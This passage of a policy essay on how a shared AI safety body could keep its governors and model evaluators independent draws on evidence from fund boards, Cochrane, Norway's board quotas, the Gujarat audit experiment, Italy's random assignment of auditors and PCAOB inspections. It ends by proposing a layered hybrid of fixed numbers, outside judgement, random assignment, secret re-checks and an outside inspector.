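The research did not settle the argument. *Board Structure and Fee-Setting in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (1997), by Peter Tufano and Matthew Sevick, found lower fees at funds whose boards were smaller and had a larger share of independent directors. But *Do Independent Directors and Chairmen Matter?* (2007), by Stephen Ferris and Xuemin Yan, found no link between a fund family's involvement in the scandals and the independence of its board or chair. A study commissioned by Fidelity, a large fund company,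 similarly found no advantage in an independent chair. Unlike Ferris and Yan, Fidelity had an obvious interest in that result, because its own head chaired its funds' boards.

When a fund merges into one run by a different company, its savers often benefit but its directors usually lose their posts. *Board Structure, Mergers, and Shareholder Wealth* (2007), by Ajay Khorana, Peter Tufano and Lei Wedge, found that badly performing funds were more likely to make such mergers if more of their directors were independent. The effect was strongest when every director was independent, not at the 75% that the SEC had chosen. Better-paid directors were less willing to approve a merger that would cost them much of their pay.

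These funds' boards were not assigned at random, so well-run fund companies may simply have chosen more independent ones. Still, the merger study gives some reason to doubt that boards really behave differently once their share of independent members passes a threshold somewhere between a majority and the whole board. It also suggests that a governor's salary can influence her as much as her ties to the industry.

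### Cochrane raises its minimum

Cochrane is an international network of researchers who review the evidence on drugs and other treatments. Doctors rely heavily on its reviews, so a drug's maker gains a lot from a favourable one. From 2014, Cochrane required the lead author and a majority of each review's authors to have no relevant financial conflict of interest. Critics thought this was too lax because almost half of a team could still have taken the maker's money.

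In 2020 Cochrane raised the minimum share of a review's authors without conflicts of interest from a majority to two-thirds. It also required the last author, usually the senior member of the team, to be free of conflicts, as well as the first. Employees of a company with a stake in the result can't be authors.

Because of rounding, the new fraction raises the requirement only for teams of some sizes. A team of five now needs four authors without conflicts instead of three, and a team of seven needs five instead of four. But a team of six still needs four, and the requirement for teams of three and four is also unchanged. For those teams, the rule that matters is the one about the last author, who has real influence over the text. It is hard to tell whether the reviews have become more accurate, since Cochrane changed several rules at once.

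Cochrane, Norway and France all started with a fixed number, saw how people responded to it, and then tightened it. In each case, someone who was not subject to the rule had the authority to tighten it. But SAFA's founding companies would have to vote to close gaps they were using themselves.

### What speaks for numbers

A fixed number is easy to check. Anyone who reads FINRA's website can count the governors and see that public governors no longer have a majority. It would be harder for outsiders to check whether the board was "free from undue influence". The dispute over the federal vaccine committee took a lawsuit and months of hearings because the law requires only that membership be "fairly balanced".

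A numerical target also makes delay harder to excuse. Norway first told companies that it would drop the quota if they voluntarily reached 40% women on their boards by 2005. They had reached 17% by then. Because the target was a number, the government could point to the shortfall and make the quota compulsory. Companies closed the gap within about two years. If the target had been to "improve balance", they could have argued, correctly, that 17% was an improvement. The penalty clearly mattered too, since the same target had achieved much less without one.

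The best argument for fixed numbers in an AI body is that they protect people who can't easily refuse a funder. Suppose a founding company that pays a third of the budget proposes a former vice-president as an independent governor, two years after she left. If the nominating committee has to judge her independence itself, rejecting her means telling its largest funder that it doesn't trust her. A rule that requires a three-year gap lets the committee reject her simply because she left too recently, so it can reach the right result even if it is weak, badly informed or afraid for its budget.

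This protection lasts only as long as the number stays the same. A powerful member that can't argue about a case can still argue for a different rule, as when the New York Stock Exchange shortened its proposed cooling-off period. But members usually have to make that argument in front of the other members, before any particular candidate is being considered.

### How far this carries over to AI

AI companies could probably game a fixed number in the same ways other companies have. That requires only a reluctance to comply and a lawyer who reads the rule closely, and AI developers employ many lawyers. The size of the effects is much harder to generalize. Nobody can predict from Norwegian boards how many AI companies would leave a body, or from American profits how much safer independent governors would make a model.

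Fixed numbers are likely to work less well for SAFA than for company boards, for three reasons. First, many of the ties that compromise a governor's independence are hard to verify, unlike a director's gender. Second, Norway could find hundreds of qualified women, but experts on frontier AI are much scarcer, so a strict number could leave seats empty. Third, Norway's parliament imposed the quota on companies that had no say in its final form, while SAFA's members would write their own.

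The number of organizations a rule covers also matters. When one unlisted Norwegian company changed its legal form, the quota still covered hundreds of others. SAFA could hardly do without one of its three founders, so there could be considerable argument about whether to enforce even a rule whose meaning is clear.

One advantage of a small membership is that gaming is easier to spot. Chang and colleagues needed 10,000 simulations to detect boards stopping at two women, because no single board looked suspicious. With one board and a handful of companies, journalists and rival members could see almost at once that the independents never held more than a one-seat lead, or that the same committee drafted every important test.

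## Alternatives to fixed numbers

A body can have someone judge each case instead of fixing a number. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses when this is worthwhile. In Kaplow's terms, a speed limit is a rule because lawmakers set the number before anyone drives, while a duty to drive safely is a standard because a court decides what it required after an accident. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to use, since drivers have to guess what a court would decide and courts have to consider each case. Writing a rule is therefore worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often.

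Suppose a shared AI safety body would spend $2 million on experts to set a sound pass mark for a test of hacking ability, then $10,000 to apply it to each model. Judging a model from scratch would cost $200,000. The pass mark saves $190,000 per model, so it pays for itself at the eleventh model. If the body judges four models a year, that takes almost three years, and by then the pass mark would probably be out of date. A fixed rule is easier to justify for checking whether evaluators' staff own shares in AI companies, because the same question comes up hundreds of times and the answer rarely needs much thought.

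So a body that makes a few unusual, high-stakes decisions should judge most of them individually and keep fixed rules for routine checks. It can reduce developers' uncertainty by publishing its reasons, which help them predict later decisions. But Kaplow's comparison is mainly about the cost of finding a good answer, and a shared safety body also faces the risk that its decision-makers have a reason to prefer a bad one.

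### The accountants' list of threats

Accountants in many countries follow an international ethics code that relies largely on judgement. An auditor looks for threats to her independence, decides how serious each one is, and then removes the cause, adds a safeguard or turns down the work. She must reach a result that a reasonable and informed outsider would accept. The code names five kinds of threat, all of which could arise at an AI evaluator.

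| Threat | Example at an AI evaluator | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | One developer provides half its income | A second evaluator reviews the report |
| Self-review | It audits a safety framework that its own staff helped to write | Another organisation audits the framework |
| Advocacy | It lobbies for a bill on a developer's behalf | It stops lobbying or gives up the audit |
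| Familiarity | The same person has led the audit for eight years | Someone else takes over |
| Intimidation | A developer hints that it will cut off access | A contract guarantees access for a fixed period |

This method can catch ties that nobody thought to list in advance, such as a professor's free access to unreleased models. The code also contains some fixed numbers. For example, the lead auditor of a listed company generally has to step down after seven years, even if she believes she is still independent.

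The weakness of this method is that the audit firm judges threats to its own independence and may lose a client if it judges them honestly. In January 2000 the SEC published a consultant's report on the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Nearly half of its American partners had admitted to breaking independence rules, through ties such as shares in companies the firm audited. When the consultant checked a random sample of partners, more than three-quarters had failed to report at least one violation. Those rules were fairly clear, and a firm has much more room to excuse itself when it must judge whether two people have become too friendly. An AI body that used this method would need someone outside the evaluator to review the evaluator's judgments.

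### Comply or explain

British listed companies have worked under "comply or explain" since the early 1990s. A company either follows each provision of a governance code or publishes its reasons for not doing so, and shareholders decide whether the reasons are good enough. In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 companies from 1998 to 2004. They found that more companies complied over time, but those that didn't often gave investors standard explanations with very little information.

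This approach suits AI standards that are new and may be wrong. A developer of open models could explain why it can't monitor users and describe the safeguard it uses instead. Meta might also find this approach easier to accept than a binding standard, because a company never has to follow a provision it dislikes. That freedom is also the main weakness, since a developer could cite "commercial confidentiality" every time.

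Explanations work better when the reader has the power to act on them. Italian town councils don't have to follow their auditors' advice, but the law encourages them to follow it or formally justify doing nothing. The auditor then reports to a national court of auditors on a form whose first question is whether there were irregularities and, if so, whether the town followed the auditor's recommendations. The court can open proceedings against a town that broke the rules. An AI body could similarly require a developer to name its alternative safeguard, and let outside governors publicly reject it if it is plainly worse.

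### When disclosure makes advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure takes little effort, and nobody has to give anything up. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that it can backfire.

In one experiment, people guessed the value of a jar of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance, with advice from people who had looked at it closely. The advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more for accurate guesses, and about $20 when they earned more for high guesses. When the guessers also knew about the incentive for high guesses, the advisers suggested about $24. Guessers discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

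The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount what they said, or because the warning made them feel entitled to. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found support for both explanations, and also found that people corrected for biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. Governors of an AI body could therefore read a developer's safety report alongside an outside evaluator's, instead of relying on a note about who paid for it.

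Later experiments gave mixed results on how general the problem is. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars but let advisers build reputations. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The second finding applies poorly to AI evaluation because the client in the experiment wanted the truth, whereas a developer that hires an evaluator may prefer a lenient report.

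Other researchers have found that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain has some stake in the original result, but the objection is reasonable. An AI expert with a conflict will usually believe her own advice, so her listeners can't tell how much to discount it.

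Recusal goes further, because the person with the conflict also stays out of the decision. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (2006), Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of committees that advised the US government on drugs. At least one member disclosed a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings, yet only 1% of members recused themselves. Excluding members with conflicts would have made most votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed which side won.

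An independent governor's recusal can tip a close vote in industry's favor. On the earlier board of five independent and four industry governors, one independent's recusal, like a vacant seat, would leave four independents, who couldn't pass a strict rule alone. A developer could force such a recusal by giving a large grant to a strict governor's university just before the vote. The body could prevent this by appointing substitute independents. It should also exclude industry governors from cases about their own companies, but it can't exclude all of them from a vote on a general testing rule, which affects every developer.

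### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed how auditors were chosen and paid, instead of asking them to disclose conflicts of interest. Since 1996 the state had required certain polluting factories to have a yearly audit, in which an outside firm visited three times to measure air and water pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The old system already had fixed limits. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off firms that filed false reports. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

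Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants had audits under new terms:

- a random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
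- staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers also had some of those plants re-measured to see how honestly their auditors reported. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for smoke particles from boilers, while the re-measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

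Across all pollutants, ordinary audits wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new terms cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end false reporting. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants with the new terms, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new terms than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the gap shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

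Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator took its harshest steps, such as cutting off the electricity, against fewer than one in ten plants that were slightly over the limit, but against more than 70% of those at over ten times the limit. Better audits therefore changed behaviour mostly where an accurate report was likely to lead to a harsh penalty. More honest AI evaluations would have a similarly limited effect if developers faced no consequences for failing them.

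Because all the changes were introduced at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomly choose which auditors could earn it. They argue that the changes reinforce each other. Re-checks deter little if lenient auditors can still win clients, random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work, and well-paid auditors can still take bribes if nobody re-checks their work. This argument is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the people doing the re-checks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

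Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and re-checks in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the research. India's national rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment of auditors, but another clause refers to audits that a project's owner assigns. The rules also leave the amount and payment of fees to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If a factory found a way to choose and pay its own auditor, much of the original conflict of interest would return.

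The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their verifiers and rely on competition and the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, expects verifiers to compete for a good reputation because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. Gujarat's auditors also competed for clients and could lose their certificates, but their prices fell below the cost of an honest audit. AI verifiers would get more public attention, which should help, but their customers would have the same reason to prefer leniency as the Gujarat auditors' clients did.

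### Choosing people by lot

Italy has tested random assignment with fewer other changes. Town councils used to choose the accountants who audited their budgets, though in practice the mayor made the choice. From December 2012 the government drew the auditors by lot from a list of qualified accountants. Their duties and the rules on their pay stayed the same. Towns switched when their current auditor's term ended, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare towns that switched early with those that switched later.

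Before the reform, 57% of auditors won a second term and 31% lived in the town they audited. Afterwards, both figures were about 1% or less. Towns' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because they collected more property tax. The national government wanted auditors to encourage these changes, though they don't directly measure honest auditing. The draw also brought in many new accountants, who explain part of the effect, but finances also improved in larger towns, which could receive only experienced auditors.

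Local politicians had ways to weaken the draw. In one region, three names are drawn for each post and the town chooses among them. This partly restores the town's ability to pick a lenient auditor, which a draw is meant to prevent. In Sicily, the city council runs the draw itself. In 2019, large towns regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

A shared AI body could also choose its independent governors by lot from a list of qualified people. This would stop companies from picking someone who already admires them. If a fifth of the people on the list leaned towards industry, a draw for five seats would still have a 67% chance of including at least one of them, but only a 6% chance of giving them a majority. The governors' independence would therefore depend heavily on who wrote the list.

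A safety body could draw ordinary citizens by lot to consider questions about acceptable risk, but recruitment can go wrong. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which advised on abortion and other subjects, had to remove seven members in 2018 because a recruiter had found them through personal contacts instead of following the random procedure.

### What a draw for AI evaluators would need

Suppose six developers each release two major models a year, and each model needs separate tests for hacking, biology, loss of control and the developer's security. That comes to 48 assignments a year, or 12 in each area. If an assignment takes a team two months, two teams could cover each area.

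Two teams are too few for a useful draw, especially if one has a conflict of interest. The body would need five teams per area, or 20 in all, to have three left to draw from after excluding one for a conflict and keeping another free. With eight people each, the teams would employ 160 people, a large part of the few hundred specialists that Brundage and colleagues estimate exist worldwide. At the $1 million a year that Thomas expects engineers to earn, they would cost $160 million a year, or about $27 million per developer. Each team would have only two or three assignments a year, so the fund would have to pay teams to stay available. In areas with only one or two competent teams, the body would have to assign work without a draw for now and re-check more of it.

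An outside administrator could run the draw, with developers allowed to reject a team only for a conflict on a published list. The administrator could publish the list of eligible teams beforehand and use a public source of random numbers, so anyone could repeat the draw. Yearly draws would waste time if a team needs months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, and Italy's auditors serve three years.

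The people who do re-checks should not be competing for the same work. Gujarat used colleges that never audited that class of plant. For AI, a government institute such as CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute could re-run a sample of the tests, if it had the staff. Rival evaluators would be a worse choice, because they might go easy on one another or exaggerate mistakes to win work. The developer would also have to keep a frozen copy of the model, since a changed model could give a different result even if the first evaluator had been honest. The results of honest tests also vary by chance, so the body would need to repeat the tests before accusing anyone.

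Even rare re-checks can change an evaluator's incentives. In the earlier example, a harsh report cost the evaluator an average of $3 million in lost business, while a softened one cost an average of $1 million because it had only a 5% chance of being discovered. If the body re-checks 20% of reports and catches four out of five of the softened ones it re-checks, the chance of discovery rises to about 20% and the average cost to $4 million. A softened report would then cost the evaluator more than a harsh one, even without a draw to remove the fear of losing the client.

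Access is harder to arrange than it was in Gujarat, where an auditor mainly needed to enter a factory. If a developer could give a friendly team more information than a strict one, that would largely defeat the purpose of the draw. Members would therefore need to promise the same access to whichever team was drawn, and the teams could pass background checks before any draw. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of a team, on the company's premises, and having an AI system summarise anything too secret to share. But if the developer's own model wrote that summary, the evaluator would be relying on a system it was supposed to judge.

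### Published dissents

A governor who loses a vote can still warn the public if the body publishes the result and her reasons. Published votes also let outsiders judge over time how independent she is. They could examine the public recommendations of the analysts who joined the boards of companies they had praised, but they have no such record for a governor who votes in secret.

Too much publicity can discourage disagreement. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) also found that new members conformed more, but that they came better prepared.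 It concluded that the overall effect was positive.

An AI safety body could publish votes and written dissents but keep the discussion private. A governor might still dissent for show once she knows her side has lost, and a board might hide a dissent by calling it a security risk. That would be harder to do if someone outside the board decided what to redact.

### Auditing the auditors

An inspector of evaluators can go beyond re-checking individual reports and examine how evaluators hire, manage conflicts of interest and reach conclusions. The existing American model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

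There is some evidence that inspection works. Several countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, even though those firms audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux, in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), found that auditors open to inspection were more willing to report serious problems than those the PCAOB could not inspect, though the countries may have differed in other ways. Inspection hasn't made audits uniformly good. In 2023 the PCAOB found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it reviewed, although it deliberately chose risky ones.

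The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, which let its staff improve the files beforehand. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. An AI body could guard against this by choosing which reports to re-check only after evaluators have submitted them, and by imposing a cooling-off period on inspectors who want to join an evaluator.

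Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of how good the audits are. This analysis could start before a government creates an inspector, but it would be limited to what evaluators agreed to show.

### A worked hybrid

A shared body could combine a few fixed numbers with judgement, random selection and repeat checks, so that a company that got past one protection would still face the others.

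| Layer | What the body does | Attack it stops | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low numerical floor | Seats seven independent governors to four from industry; bans shares and recent employment | A large funder pushes through its former vice-president | A candidate meets every number but shares the companies' views |
| Judgement | Outsiders review each candidate's ties and may reject people who pass the floor, but not admit those who fail | A professor with a developer's grants takes an independent seat | The reviewers depend on the companies |
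| Random assignment and central pay | An outside administrator draws and pays the evaluator | A developer shops for leniency or punishes a harsh report | A drawn evaluator softens its report anyway |
| Secret re-checks | A separate institute re-runs 20% of the tests | An evaluator softens its report or skips the work | The evaluator learns which reports will be checked |
| Outside inspector | Examines the draw, the re-checks and the evaluators every year | Someone rigs the draw or leaks the list | The inspector depends on the companies or on a hostile government |

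Suppose a developer wants a mild report on a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, and one of the five biology teams is willing to write it. If the developer can choose, it can hire that team every time. Under the draw, it gets that team one time in five. The re-checks catch 16% of softened reports, so a softened report gets through for about 17% of such models. A team that softened six reports would have a 65% chance of being caught at least once, and could then lose its accreditation.

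These figures hold only if the layers fail independently. If the same companies choose the reviewers, run the draw and pay the inspector, the same pressure could weaken every layer at once. The administrator, the re-testing institute and the inspector should therefore have different funders where possible, and none of them should need the companies' approval for its next budget.

The founders of SAFA could set up most of this by contract, without waiting for a law. They would also have to limit their own power to undo it, since Italy's large towns partly undid the draw for auditors. A charter could require both the independent governors and the outside inspector to consent before anyone changed the numbers, the draw or the share of reports that the institute re-checks.
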